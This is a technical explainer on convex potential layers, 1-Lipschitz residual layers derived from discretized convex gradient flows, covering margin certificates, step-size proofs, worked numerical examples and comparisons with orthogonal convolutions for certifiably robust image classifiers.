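# Convex potential layers: 1-Lipschitz residual layers from discretized gradient flows

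## Certified robustness and the problem of 1-Lipschitz residual layers

A convex potential layer (CPL) is a neural network layer, so far used mainly in image classifiers. It adds a correction to its input and returns an output of the same dimension. Its formula guarantees that any two outputs are no farther apart than the corresponding inputs. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* to build deep classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the image.

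A classifier here is a function f that takes an image, written as a vector x of d numbers, and returns K scores, one per class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3072 and K = 10. A perturbation is a vector added to x. Its ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and researchers give perturbation sizes as fractions with denominator 255, the number of steps in an 8-bit colour value. A perturbation of size 108/255 ≈ 0.4235 can change a single colour value by 108 steps, or all 3072 by just under two steps each.

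Perturbations too small for a person to notice often change the label an ordinary network assigns. The best-known defence, adversarial training, searches for damaging perturbations during training and teaches the network to resist them, but the search never covers every perturbation. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe how defences repeatedly work against known attacks and then fail against stronger or merely better-tuned ones.

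A certificate removes the need to search for adversarial perturbations. It consists of a radius, computed for a given image, and a proof that no perturbation of that size or smaller changes the network's label. The proof does not show that the label is correct, and a network that is confidently wrong about an image can have a large certified radius there. The usual measure, certified accuracy at ε, therefore counts the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. This is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy at ε, since some images may be robust even though no proof is available.

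One way to get a certificate is exact verification, but this is NP-complete for common networks, so it does not scale to networks of practical size. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the majority vote. It works with any network, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and labeling one image can take hundreds of passes. The approach behind the CPL gives a deterministic guarantee in a single pass, but it requires a bound on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes.

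### The Lipschitz constant and the margin certificate

The measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant of f, the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

A map is 1-Lipschitz if this holds with L = 1, that is, if its outputs are never farther apart than its inputs.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear map x ↦ Wx is the spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the largest singular value of W and the most that W can stretch any vector. For example, the 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 triples vectors along one axis and halves them along the other, so its spectral norm is 3. Wherever a nonlinear map is differentiable, its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, describes how it acts on very small changes. The map's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian at any point. The activation function ReLU keeps positive numbers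 and sets negative ones to zero. Its slope is 0 or 1, so its constant is 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the sigmoid, another common activation function, has a constant of 1/4, correcting earlier work that had put it at 1.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turned the constant into a certificate. Call the correct class's score minus the highest other score the margin. If f has Lipschitz constant at most L, and at x

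margin > √2 · L · ε,

then no perturbation of size ε or less changes the label. Meunier and colleagues rely on the same statement as their Proposition 1.

The factor √2 comes from the worst-case change in the scores. A perturbation of size ε moves the score vector by at most Lε in Euclidean norm. To overturn the label, it must shrink the margin between the correct score and a rival's. Lowering the correct score by a₁ and raising the rival's by a₂ shrinks the margin by a₁ + a₂, where a₁² + a₂² ≤ (Lε)². This sum is largest when a₁ = a₂ = Lε/√2, so the margin shrinks by at most √2 · Lε.

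Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives the correct class a score of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.3. The margin is 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.424. In the worst case, a perturbation of that size lowers the correct class's score by 0.3 and raises the runner-up's by 0.3, so both become 0.6. The radius is just above 108/255 ≈ 0.4235, so the image counts towards certified accuracy at 108/255. If the best known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L were 2, the same scores would give a radius of 0.212, enough for 36/255 but not for 72/255.

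Multiplying every score by ten does not increase the certified radius, because it multiplies L by ten as well. We can therefore fix L = 1 from the start without losing anything, since dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant leaves its labels and certified radii unchanged. The certified radius depends on the margin relative to L, and an ordinary network can have a large margin but also a very large L. Brau and colleagues plot a CIFAR-10 image on which a ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer network, has a margin of 10.2 that falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the inequality above, that network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24.

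The factor of √2 can sometimes be improved. If the last layer is linear, with a weight vector wᵢ for each class i, the difference between the scores of classes i and j cannot change faster than ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ times the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it. Tsuzuku and colleagues give this as a second version of the certificate and use it in their experiments. It is tighter when the weight vectors of the competing classes are close together.

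### From one layer to a deep network

The exact Lipschitz constant of a whole network is hard to compute, but the product of its layers' constants is an upper bound. If g stretches distances by at most L₁ and f by at most L₂, then applying g and then f stretches them by at most L₁L₂. Bias vectors do not affect this bound, because they cancel when two outputs of the same affine map are subtracted.

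For a network with ordinary training, this product usually far overestimates the Lipschitz constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their bound for one small network was about 40 times the true constant, and the median certified radius was 0.012. They estimated the true constant from the steepest gradients they could find, so the factor of 40 may be somewhat too high. When they trained the same architecture with a loss that takes the bound into account, the bound fell to about 1.4 times the estimated constant and the median radius rose to 1.02. The product rule is therefore usable, but only for networks built with it in mind.

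The simplest way to keep the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants small is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of 1024, whereas any number of layers with a constant of 1 gives a product of 1. ReLU is already 1-Lipschitz, and dividing a linear layer's matrix by its spectral norm makes that layer 1-Lipschitz too.

This recipe gives valid certificates, but the networks train badly. Training sends a gradient backwards from the output to the input, and each layer multiplies it by the layer's transposed Jacobian, which in a 1-Lipschitz layer can shorten the gradient but not lengthen it. For example, dividing the matrix with 3 and 0.5 on its diagonal by 3 gives stretch factors of 1 and 1/6, so five such layers make a gradient along the second axis 7776 times shorter. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz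 Constrained Convolutional Networks*, call this gradient norm attenuation and credit the observation to Anil, Lucas and Grosse. The early layers learn slowly, and the trained network's output changes much less with its input than a Lipschitz constant of 1 allows. The network therefore separates its scores less, which makes its margins and certificates smaller than they need to be.

### What a skip connection does to the bound

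Ordinary deep networks deal with vanishing gradients by means of the residual layer, x + g(x). The learned part g, the branch, computes a correction, and the skip connection passes x along untouched, so that a gradient always has an open path backwards. It would be natural to use the same device in a 1-Lipschitz network. The difficulty is that Lipschitz constants add when functions add. By the triangle inequality,

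‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + Lip(g)) ‖x − x′‖.

This bound is above 1 unless g is constant, and it compounds with depth. Even with Lip(g) = 0.1, the bound after twenty layers is 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7, which shrinks the radius in the worked example from 0.424 to 0.063. With Lip(g) = 1, it is over a million.

One remedy is a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)g(x), with α between 0 and 1 and a 1-Lipschitz branch g. The Lipschitz constants of the two terms then add up to 1. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, cite the addition rule as the reason for using such averages. But the skip connection carries only the fraction α of its input. At α = 1/2, less than a millionth of the original signal remains on the direct path after twenty layers, which defeats much of the purpose of a skip connection.

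The bound 1 + Lip(g) is the best possible given only Lip(g), because some branches attain it. For example, if g(x) = 0.1x, then x + g(x) stretches every distance by exactly 1.1. For other branches the bound is much too large. Let x be a single number. If g(x) = 2 ReLU(x), then x + g(x) has slope 3 for positive x, which matches the bound. If g(x) = −2 ReLU(x), then x + g(x) equals −x for positive x and x for negative x, so it is −|x|, which is 1-Lipschitz. Both branches have a Lipschitz constant of 2 but move x in opposite directions, and the triangle inequality, which gives the bound, does not account for direction.

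### Orthogonal layers and the convex potential layer

By 2021 researchers had two answers to these difficulties. The more established one was to drop the residual form and use orthogonal layers to preserve the gradient. An orthogonal layer's linear map preserves all distances. Its matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, so every singular value equals 1 and neither signals nor gradients shrink. A layer that reduces the number of dimensions must shrink some distances, so the best option there is a semi-orthogonal matrix, which is 1-Lipschitz but loses part of its input.

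For dense matrices there are many methods of enforcing orthogonality. Image networks mostly use convolutions, linear maps that slide one small filter across the whole image, and making the filter's own matrix orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. Three constructions addressed this:

- BCOP, from Li and colleagues, composes filters of size 2 × 1 and 1 × 2, each orthogonal by design. The set of orthogonal convolutions falls into separate pieces, and gradient descent cannot cross from one piece to another. Doubling the number of channels joins up the pieces that BCOP can express, at the cost of four times as many parameters.
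- The Cayley layer, from Trockman and Kolter, starts from any square matrix B, forms A = B − Bᵀ and computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal. The Fourier transform splits a convolution on an n × n image into n² small matrices, and the layer has to invert every one of them.
- SOC, which Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, proposed, uses the exponential of A instead. Transposing A flips its sign, so the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), its inverse. The layer adds up the first terms of the exponential series. With twelve terms and ‖A‖ at most 1.8, the result differs from an exactly orthogonal map by less than 0.000003 in spectral norm.

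All three are linear, so the network still needs an activation between them. ReLU does not preserve gradients, because its slope is zero for negative inputs. These networks typically use GroupSort instead, which sorts the values within small groups. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and replaces each pair with its maximum and minimum.

The other answer keeps the skip connection and structures the branch so that the sum is 1-Lipschitz for any weights. This is the convex potential layer (CPL), x − (2/‖W‖²) W σ(Wᵀx + b), where W is a d × k weight matrix, b is a bias vector and σ is a non-decreasing 1-Lipschitz activation such as ReLU. The branch applies Wᵀ before the activation and W after it, and the minus sign makes the branch counteract differences between inputs. In one dimension, with W = 1 and b = 0, the formula reduces to x − 2 ReLU(x), the function −|x| from above. The layer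 requires no orthogonalized matrix and contains the activation, which is why Brau and colleagues list the CPL under "non-linear parameterization", apart from BCOP, Cayley and SOC.

In exchange, the layer is only guaranteed not to expand distances. It can still shrink them, so some attenuation may return. The guarantee also depends on the size of the correction. If the 2 is replaced with a 3, the one-dimensional layer has slope −2 for positive x, so it doubles distances there and is no longer 1-Lipschitz.

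## Deriving the layer and its step size from a convex potential

The residual layer x + g(x) has the same form as one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation. Suppose a point at x moves with velocity F(x), so dx/dt = F(x). The explicit Euler method holds this velocity fixed for a short time h and moves the point to x + hF(x). A residual network with branches g = hF therefore takes a series of Euler steps, with a different velocity field in each layer. Meunier and colleagues used this correspondence to build 1-Lipschitz residual layers. They first looked for velocity fields whose exact motion never increases the distance between two points, and then for a step size h at which the Euler step keeps that property.

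### Two points moving downhill

Let f be a function that assigns a number to every point x, and let a point move downhill on it:

dx/dt = −∇f(x).

The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of f, which points in the direction of steepest ascent. Mathematicians call this motion the gradient flow of f, and f its potential. Now release two points, x and z, and differentiate their squared distance, writing ⟨·,·⟩ for the inner product:

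d/dt ‖x − z‖² = −2⟨x − z, ∇f(x) − ∇f(z)⟩.

If f is convex, its graph lies on or above each of its tangent planes. Comparing f(z) with the tangent plane at x, and f(x) with the tangent plane at z, gives

f(z) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), z − x⟩ and f(x) ≥ f(z) + ⟨∇f(z), x − z⟩.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the values of f and leaves ⟨x − z, ∇f(x) − ∇f(z)⟩ ≥ 0, so the squared distance never increases. In one dimension, this is because the slope of a convex function does not decrease from left to right, so the right-hand point's leftward velocity is at least that of the left-hand point. The map from a starting point to its position at any later time is therefore 1-Lipschitz, however steep f is. This also holds if the potential changes over time, as long as it stays convex.

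For a general velocity field F, the derivative of the squared distance is 2⟨x − z, F(x) − F(z)⟩, and its sign depends on the Jacobian J of F. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and a skew-symmetric part A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, for which Aᵀ = −A. The skew part has no effect on distances, because ⟨v, Av⟩ = ⟨Aᵀv, v⟩ = −⟨Av, v⟩, and a number equal to its own negative is zero. Proposition 2 of Meunier and colleagues turns this into a two-sided bound. If the eigenvalues of S lie between μ and λ at every point, then

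e^(μt) ‖x₀ − z₀‖ ≤ ‖x_t − z_t‖ ≤ e^(λt) ‖x₀ − z₀‖,

where the subscripts mark the time. Their version also lets μ and λ vary with time. The flow is 1-Lipschitz if λ ≤ 0. For F = −∇f the Jacobian is minus the matrix of second derivatives of f. That matrix is symmetric, and for a convex f it has no negative eigenvalues, so λ = 0 is a valid bound.

An earlier criterion, from Haber and Ruthotto, used the eigenvalues of J itself and took non-positive real parts as a sign of stability. *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020), by Celledoni, Ehrhardt and colleagues, warns that this can lead to wrong conclusions when the field changes with time. It can also mislead when the field does not change with time. For example, let F(x) = Mx, where M has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1). Both eigenvalues of M are −1, but its symmetric part has eigenvalues 4 and −6. Two points that start at a separation of (1,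 1) go from 1.41 apart to 4.06 apart at time 1. The points eventually converge, but a classifier that computes its scores from the state at time 1 would receive a perturbation almost three times its original size.

Since a skew part is harmless, we can add one to the gradient flow. Corollary 1 of Meunier and colleagues covers the field

F(x) = −∇f(x) + Ax, with f convex and A skew-symmetric.

The term Ax on its own rotates space and preserves every distance. It has to be linear, up to a constant shift, because the paper also shows that a field whose Jacobian is skew-symmetric everywhere has zero second derivatives. Not every non-expansive field is a sum of this kind, and the paper leaves the search for other parametrizations open.

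### How long a step can be

An Euler step can overshoot because it uses the slope at its starting point throughout, whereas the exact flow follows the slope as it changes. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) introduces this problem using the potential whose gradient is x, which in one dimension is f(x) = x²/2. The exact flow multiplies every distance by e^(−t) after time t. An Euler step of size h sends x to (1 − h)x, so it multiplies distances by |1 − h|. This factor is at most 1 for h up to 2, but at h = 3 distances double.

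A steeper bowl needs a shorter step. For f(x) = Lx²/2 the factor is |1 − hL|, and the longest safe step is 2/L. The same limit applies to every convex function that curves no more than this bowl. A function is L-smooth if its gradient is L-Lipschitz, that is, if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(z)‖ ≤ L‖x − z‖ for all x and z. Proposition 3 of Meunier and colleagues states that if f is convex and L-smooth, the map

x ↦ x − h∇f(x) is 1-Lipschitz whenever 0 ≤ h ≤ 2/L.

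To prove it, write v = x − z for the difference between two inputs and g = ∇f(x) − ∇f(z) for the difference between their gradients. The outputs differ by v − hg, and

‖v − hg‖² = ‖v‖² − 2h⟨v, g⟩ + h²‖g‖².

The middle term is the contraction inherited from the flow, and the last term is the overshoot. Convexity makes ⟨v, g⟩ non-negative, but that alone does not show that the contraction outweighs the overshoot. For this we need a lower bound on ⟨v, g⟩ in terms of ‖g‖². The gradient of a convex L-smooth function satisfies exactly such a bound, known as co-coercivity:

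⟨v, g⟩ ≥ (1/L)‖g‖².

Substituting it gives

‖v − hg‖² ≤ ‖v‖² − h(2/L − h)‖g‖²,

and for h between 0 and 2/L the subtracted term is not negative.

Co-coercivity itself has a short proof, which uses convexity and smoothness in separate places. Fix x and tilt f by subtracting a linear function: p(y) = f(y) − ⟨∇f(x), y⟩. The gradient of p is zero at y = x, and because p is convex, x is a minimum. Now start at z, where the gradient of p is −g, and take a gradient step of size 1/L. Because p is L-smooth, it lies below a parabola of curvature L, and the step lowers it by at least ‖g‖²/(2L). It cannot fall below its minimum, so p(z) − p(x) ≥ ‖g‖²/(2L), which written out is

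f(z) − f(x) − ⟨∇f(x), z − x⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/(2L).

Exchanging x and z gives a second inequality, and adding the two gives co-coercivity. Conversely, a convex function with a co-coercive gradient is L-smooth. This equivalence is the Baillon–Haddad theorem. *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues, 2023) bases its version of the layer on this theorem.

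Both assumptions are necessary. The nonconvex function f(x) = −x²/2 gives the step (1 + h)x, which expands distances for every positive h. Without smoothness, no fixed step size prevents expansion everywhere. For example, the convex function f(x) = x⁴/4 has gradient x³, and a step with h = 0.1 takes 3 to 0.3 and 4 to −2.4, which increases the distance between them from 1 to 2.7.

It also matters that the field is a gradient. A skew-symmetric field Ax is Lipschitz and its exact flow preserves distances, yet its Euler step satisfies

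‖v + hAv‖² = ‖v‖² + h²‖Av‖²,

so it expands every difference that A does not send to zero. Meunier and colleagues print this identity, for h = 1, without the squares, in which form it is false, but their conclusion that the explicit step fails for the skew part is right. They therefore split each time step into two parts, one for −∇f and one for A, and treat the parts by different methods. The convex potential layer comes from the first part alone.

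### Choosing the potential

It remains to choose a family of convex functions that training can adjust and whose gradient is cheap to compute. Meunier and colleagues started from the input-convex neural network of Amos, Xu and Kolter, a network whose output is a convex function of its input, and used the version with one layer:

f(x) = Σᵢ φ(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, k.

Here w₁, …, w_k are the columns of the d × k matrix W, the numbers bᵢ are biases, and φ is a convex function of one variable. Each term is convex because it applies a convex function to an affine one, and a sum of convex functions is convex. By the chain rule, each term has gradient wᵢφ′(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ). With σ = φ′, the sum is

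∇f(x) = Wσ(Wᵀx + b).

This is a small neural network with one hidden layer of k neurons. There is no need to compute φ or f. One can choose σ first and take φ to be its integral, which is convex exactly when σ is non-decreasing. For ReLU, φ(t) is t²/2 for positive t and 0 otherwise, so each neuron adds a term to the potential that is zero on one side of a hyperplane and grows quadratically on the other.

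The smoothness constant follows by passing a difference v = x − z through the branch. Multiplication by Wᵀ stretches v by at most ‖W‖, the activation does not stretch it if σ is 1-Lipschitz, and multiplication by W stretches it by at most ‖W‖ again. So f is L-smooth with L = ‖W‖², the longest step that this constant allows is h = 2/‖W‖², and the Euler step is the convex potential layer:

x ↦ x − (2/‖W‖²) Wσ(Wᵀx + b).

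Training can change W and b freely because the step size adjusts to W. However, underestimating ‖W‖ makes the step too long, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

‖W‖² is always an upper bound on the branch's Lipschitz constant, but it can be larger than necessary. Suppose the input is a single number and the layer has two ReLU neurons with weights 1 and −1 and no biases. Then ‖W‖² = 2, and the formula sets h = 1. But the two neurons are never active together, so the branch Wσ(Wᵀx) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has Lipschitz constant 1. The layer with h = 1 maps every input to 0, although h = 2 would also keep it 1-Lipschitz and would map x to −x, which preserves all distances.

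### A direct proof, and what it requires of the activation

The same guarantee follows without any mention of a potential. Let u = Wᵀx + b and v = Wᵀz + b now stand for the pre-activations of the two inputs, the numbers that enter the activation, and let δ = σ(u) − σ(v). For each neuron i,

δᵢ² ≤ δᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ).

This holds because σ is non-decreasing, so that δᵢ never has the opposite sign to uᵢ − vᵢ, and 1-Lipschitz, so that δᵢ is no larger in absolute value. Summing over the neurons gives

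‖δ‖² ≤ ⟨δ, u − v⟩ = ⟨δ, Wᵀ(x − z)⟩ = ⟨Wδ, x − z⟩.

The biases have cancelled. The outputs of the layer differ by x − z − hWδ, whose squared length is

‖x − z‖² − 2h⟨Wδ, x − z⟩ + h²‖Wδ‖² ≤ ‖x − z‖² − h(2 − h‖W‖²)‖δ‖².

The right-hand side is at most ‖x − z‖² for every h between 0 and 2/‖W‖². The proof again uses co-coercivity, established neuron by neuron.

For the argument to hold, the activation σ must act on each number separately, be non-decreasing and be 1-Lipschitz. It need not be differentiable, so ReLU is allowed despite its kink, and σ(0) can take any value. Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small positive slope for negative inputs, also meets these conditions, as do tanh and the identity. If σ has a Lipschitz constant ℓ other than 1, the same argument limits the step size to 2/(ℓ‖W‖²). The sigmoid, with constant 1/4, would allow steps of up to 8/‖W‖².

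Activations that decrease somewhere do not qualify. For example, if σ is the absolute value, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer is x − 2|x|, which equals 3x for negative x and so triples distances there. GELU and SiLU, two smooth activations common in recent networks, also decrease over part of the negative axis. MaxMin fails because it can reverse the direction of the difference between two inputs, which violates the inequality for δ. It sends (0, 3) to (3, 0) and (1, 2) to (2, 1), so the difference between the pairs changes from (−1, 1) to (1, −1).

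### One neuron in the plane

Let W be the single column (3, 4)ᵀ, with b = 0 and σ = ReLU. Then ‖W‖ = 5, and the step size is h = 2/25 = 0.08.

The point (1, 1) has pre-activation 3 + 4 = 7. The layer subtracts 0.08 · 7 · (3, 4) = (1.68, 2.24) and returns (−0.68, −1.24). The point (−1, 0) has pre-activation −3, which ReLU sets to zero, so it doesn't move. The distance between the two points falls from √5 ≈ 2.236 to √1.64 ≈ 1.281.

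The direct proof accounts for the whole decrease. Here δ = 7 and the pre-activations differ by 10, so δ² = 49 is 21 less than δ(u − v) = 70. The squared distance therefore drops by 2h · 21 = 3.36, from 5 to 1.64. When both points are active, meaning their pre-activations are positive, δ² equals δ(u − v) and the distance stays the same. For example, (2, 0) moves to (0.56, −1.92), which is √2 from the image of (1, 1), just as the original points are √2 apart.

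The layer folds the plane along the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0, reflecting points on the positive side across the line and leaving the rest unchanged. It therefore shortens only distances between points on opposite sides. Meunier and colleagues point out that a layer with one ReLU neuron and no bias is the Householder activation, which Singla, Singla and Feizi had proposed for orthogonal networks. MaxMin is also a special case, although it cannot serve as σ. With W = (−1, 1)ᵀ, the layer adds ReLU(x₂ − x₁) to the first entry and subtracts it from the second, so the larger entry comes first.

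The step size determines how far an active point moves. At h = 1/25 it lands on the line, and at h = 2/25 it lands at its mirror image across the line. At h = 3/25 it lands on the other side, twice as far from the line as it started. For example, (0.6, 0.8) moves to (−1.2, −1.6) and (1.2, 1.6) moves to (−2.4, −3.2). These two points differ along the direction of W, and the distance between them grows from 1 to 2. The distance between (1, 1) and (−1, 0) also grows, from 2.236 to 2.417.

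A network with steps that are too long may still train well. Meunier and colleagues trained image classifiers with h fixed at 0.01, 0.1 or 1, regardless of the norm of W. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose with the step size, from 78.5% to 82.2% to 85.1%. Under a gradient-based attack of size 36/255, it stayed between 61.0% and 63.0%. But the Lipschitz constants of these networks were unknown, so their margins could not be used to certify robustness.

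### Implicit steps

The limit on h comes from using the gradient at the start of the step. The implicit Euler method uses the gradient at the end:

x⁺ = x − h∇f(x⁺).

Let z⁺ be the result for a second input z, and let g⁺ = ∇f(x⁺) − ∇f(z⁺). Rearranging the two equations gives x − z = (x⁺ − z⁺) + hg⁺, and therefore

‖x − z‖² = ‖x⁺ − z⁺‖² + 2h⟨x⁺ − z⁺, g⁺⟩ + h²‖g⁺‖² ≥ ‖x⁺ − z⁺‖².

Convexity makes the inner product non-negative, so the step is 1-Lipschitz for every positive h, with no smoothness condition. Sherry and colleagues note that no explicit Runge–Kutta method, including Euler's, has this unconditional property.

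The drawback is that x⁺ appears on both sides. Solving for it means minimizing ½‖y − x‖² + hf(y) over all points y, which is called a proximal step. The network would have to do this in every layer for every input. Meunier and colleagues implemented it and found that training took prohibitively long and the preliminary results were not competitive. The minimization has a closed form for certain W, such as those with suitable orthogonality, and earlier work on proximal neural networks used this. Sherry and colleagues object that such constraints are hard to enforce on convolutions, whereas a limit on the norm is easy to enforce.

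Even if the solver took no compute, the implicit step would contract more than the explicit one. For the single neuron above with h = 2/25, it divides a positive pre-activation by 1 + 25h = 3. The point (1, 1) moves to about (0.44, 0.25), staying on the same side of the line, and distances between active points along the direction of W shrink to a third. The explicit step with the same h leaves those distances unchanged. This is a reason to prefer the explicit step at its upper limit when gradients must not vanish, although the comparison covers a single neuron and does not by itself explain the poor preliminary results.

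### The skew part: Cayley and SOC

For the skew-symmetric part of the field the aim is to preserve distances exactly. Let A be the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), whose flow rotates the plane. One explicit Euler step with h = 1 multiplies all distances by √2, and ten steps multiply them by 32. An implicit step divides them by √2, and ten divide them by 32. (Meunier and colleagues describe the implicit step as norm-increasing. It shrinks norms, but either way it does not preserve them.)

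The midpoint method lies between the two. It applies A to the average of the old and the new point:

x⁺ = x + A(x + x⁺)/2, which gives x⁺ = (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2)x.

This preserves norms. The change x⁺ − x equals A applied to (x + x⁺)/2, so it is perpendicular to x + x⁺. Their inner product, ‖x⁺‖² − ‖x‖², is therefore zero. The map is linear, so it also preserves distances. In the example, it rotates the plane by 53.1 degrees. Its matrix is, up to the sign and scale of A, the Cayley transform, which is the basis of Trockman and Kolter's layer.

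Because the skew field is linear, one can also solve its equation exactly. The solution after time t is exp(tA)x, which for t = 1 rotates the example by one radian, or 57.3 degrees. Singla and Feizi approximate this matrix exponential in SOC. Meunier and colleagues thus obtain both kinds of orthogonal layer, Cayley and SOC, by discretizing the skew part of the same equation whose gradient part they discretize to get the CPL.

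Since MaxMin is a convex potential layer, a network that alternates orthogonal layers with MaxMin also fits the two-part scheme. Meunier and colleagues did not combine the two parts in their experiments. Others had already studied the skew part in detail, and Meunier and colleagues built their networks from the gradient part.

### Parallel derivations

*Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks* (Celledoni, Murari and colleagues, 2022) derives the same layer using numerical analysis, with the step size limit h ≤ 2/‖W‖². It cites Meunier and colleagues as well as *Structure preserving deep learning*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers that already contained the gradient flow of a potential built from a function γ with γ′ = σ.

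Their main interest was in networks that also contain expanding layers. For this they required γ to be strongly convex, which means that its slope increases at no less than some fixed positive rate. If the whole potential is strongly convex with constant μ, two trajectories approach each other at least as fast as e^(−μt), and the surplus contraction can pay for expansion elsewhere. With orthogonal weights and a leaky ReLU of slope 1/2 on the negative side, a contracting step of size h₁ and an expanding one of size h₂ together form a 1-Lipschitz map if

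(1 + h₂)√(1 − h₁ + h₁²) ≤ 1.

At h₁ = 1/2, this allows an expanding step up to about 0.155. Celledoni and colleagues note that the contracting layer on its own needs only a convex γ, as in the CPL.

Sherry and colleagues, who do not cite the CPL paper, treated the explicit Euler step as one case of a 1979 theorem by Dahlquist and Jeltsch. The theorem assigns each Runge–Kutta method a number r that measures how well the method preserves contraction. With a 1-Lipschitz activation, a step is non-expansive if h‖W‖² ≤ 2r. The Euler method has r = 1, which gives the familiar bound h‖W‖² ≤ 2. Heun's method and the classical fourth-order method follow the exact flow more closely but also have r = 1, so the theorem does not allow them larger steps. In an image-denoising experiment, networks built on the three methods performed almost identically, so approximating the flow more accurately did not help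 on that task. At the start of training, one forward and backward pass over five images took 102 milliseconds with Euler, 212 with Heun and 443 with the fourth-order method.

A CPL shortens its step when ‖W‖ grows, whereas Sherry and colleagues kept the total time h of a layer fixed and divided it into as many equal steps as the step-size limit requires, all with the same weights. If h = 1 and ‖W‖² = 9, a single step can be no longer than 2/9 ≈ 0.222, so the layer takes five steps of 0.2. The network becomes deeper during training without gaining parameters. Their CIFAR-10 classifier went from 15 steps to as many as 63, and the time for a forward and backward pass over 512 images rose from 20 to 83 milliseconds.

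Their analysis also gives a reason to keep h below the limit in some applications. With the identity as activation, W = 1 and h = 2, the layer is x ↦ −x, and applying it repeatedly alternates between x and −x without converging unless x = 0. If h is at most 2α/‖W‖² for some α below 1, the layer is an averaged operator, a mixture of the identity with weight 1 − α and a 1-Lipschitz map with weight α. Applying an averaged operator repeatedly converges whenever it has a fixed point. Image-restoration algorithms that call a denoiser hundreds of times need this property. In experiments by Sherry and colleagues, repeated use of a standard unconstrained denoiser diverged, while theirs converged. A classifier applies each of its layers once, so it can use the full step. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) allows any h from 0 to 2/‖W‖², which covers both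 uses.

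## How much the layer contracts and how rescaling each neuron reduces it

The step size 2/‖W‖² stops a convex potential layer from increasing distances, but the layer can still reduce them, and a deep network can reduce them many times over. The layer's Jacobian gives the amount. Let D be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the slopes of the activation, σ′(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ), one for each neuron. By the chain rule, a layer with step size h has the Jacobian

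J = I − hWDWᵀ.

The entries of D lie in [0, 1] because σ is non-decreasing and 1-Lipschitz. With ReLU, they are 1 for active neurons and 0 for inactive ones.

### The eigenvalues of the Jacobian

The matrix WDWᵀ is symmetric, and for any vector v of length 1

vᵀWDWᵀv = Σᵢ Dᵢᵢ(wᵢᵀv)².

This sum is at least 0 and at most ‖Wᵀv‖², which is at most ‖W‖². The eigenvalues of WDWᵀ therefore lie between 0 and ‖W‖², and those of J lie between 1 − h‖W‖² and 1. For h = 2/‖W‖², the eigenvalues of J lie in [−1, 1].

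J is symmetric, which limits the functions a layer can represent. It multiplies a small change along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue, and because of the symmetry, only changes made up of directions with eigenvalue 1 or −1 keep their length. A direction has eigenvalue 1 if it is orthogonal to the weight vectors of all neurons with non-zero slope. Eigenvalue −1 is harder to reach, because Wᵀ must stretch the direction by the full factor ‖W‖, and every neuron whose pre-activation changes along it must have slope 1.

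Suppose all neurons have slope 1, and let s be a singular value of W divided by ‖W‖. The CPL multiplies lengths in the corresponding direction by |1 − 2s²|, whereas a linear layer that divides W by its spectral norm multiplies them by s. These factors are 0.98 and 0.1 at s = 0.1, and 0.02 and 0.7 at s = 0.7. The skip connection nearly preserves lengths in directions where W has little effect, but the CPL shrinks lengths more than the linear layer does when s is between 0.5 and 1.

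### Twenty layers with the same weights

Let W be diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and use ReLU without biases. Then ‖W‖ = 2 and h = 1/2. Where both coordinates of the input are positive, both neurons are active and

J = I − ½ · diag(4, 1) = diag(−1, 0.5).

The layer sends (1, 1) to (−1, 0.5). In the next layer, the first neuron is inactive and leaves its coordinate at −1, while the second halves its coordinate again. After twenty such layers, the second coordinate has shrunk by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2) start at a distance of 1 and end less than a millionth apart. A gradient along the second direction shrinks by the same factor during backpropagation.

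This happens because the neurons share a single step size, which suits the first neuron, whose weight vector has length 2. On its own, the second neuron could use a step size four times as large, h = 2, which would reflect its coordinate instead of halving it.

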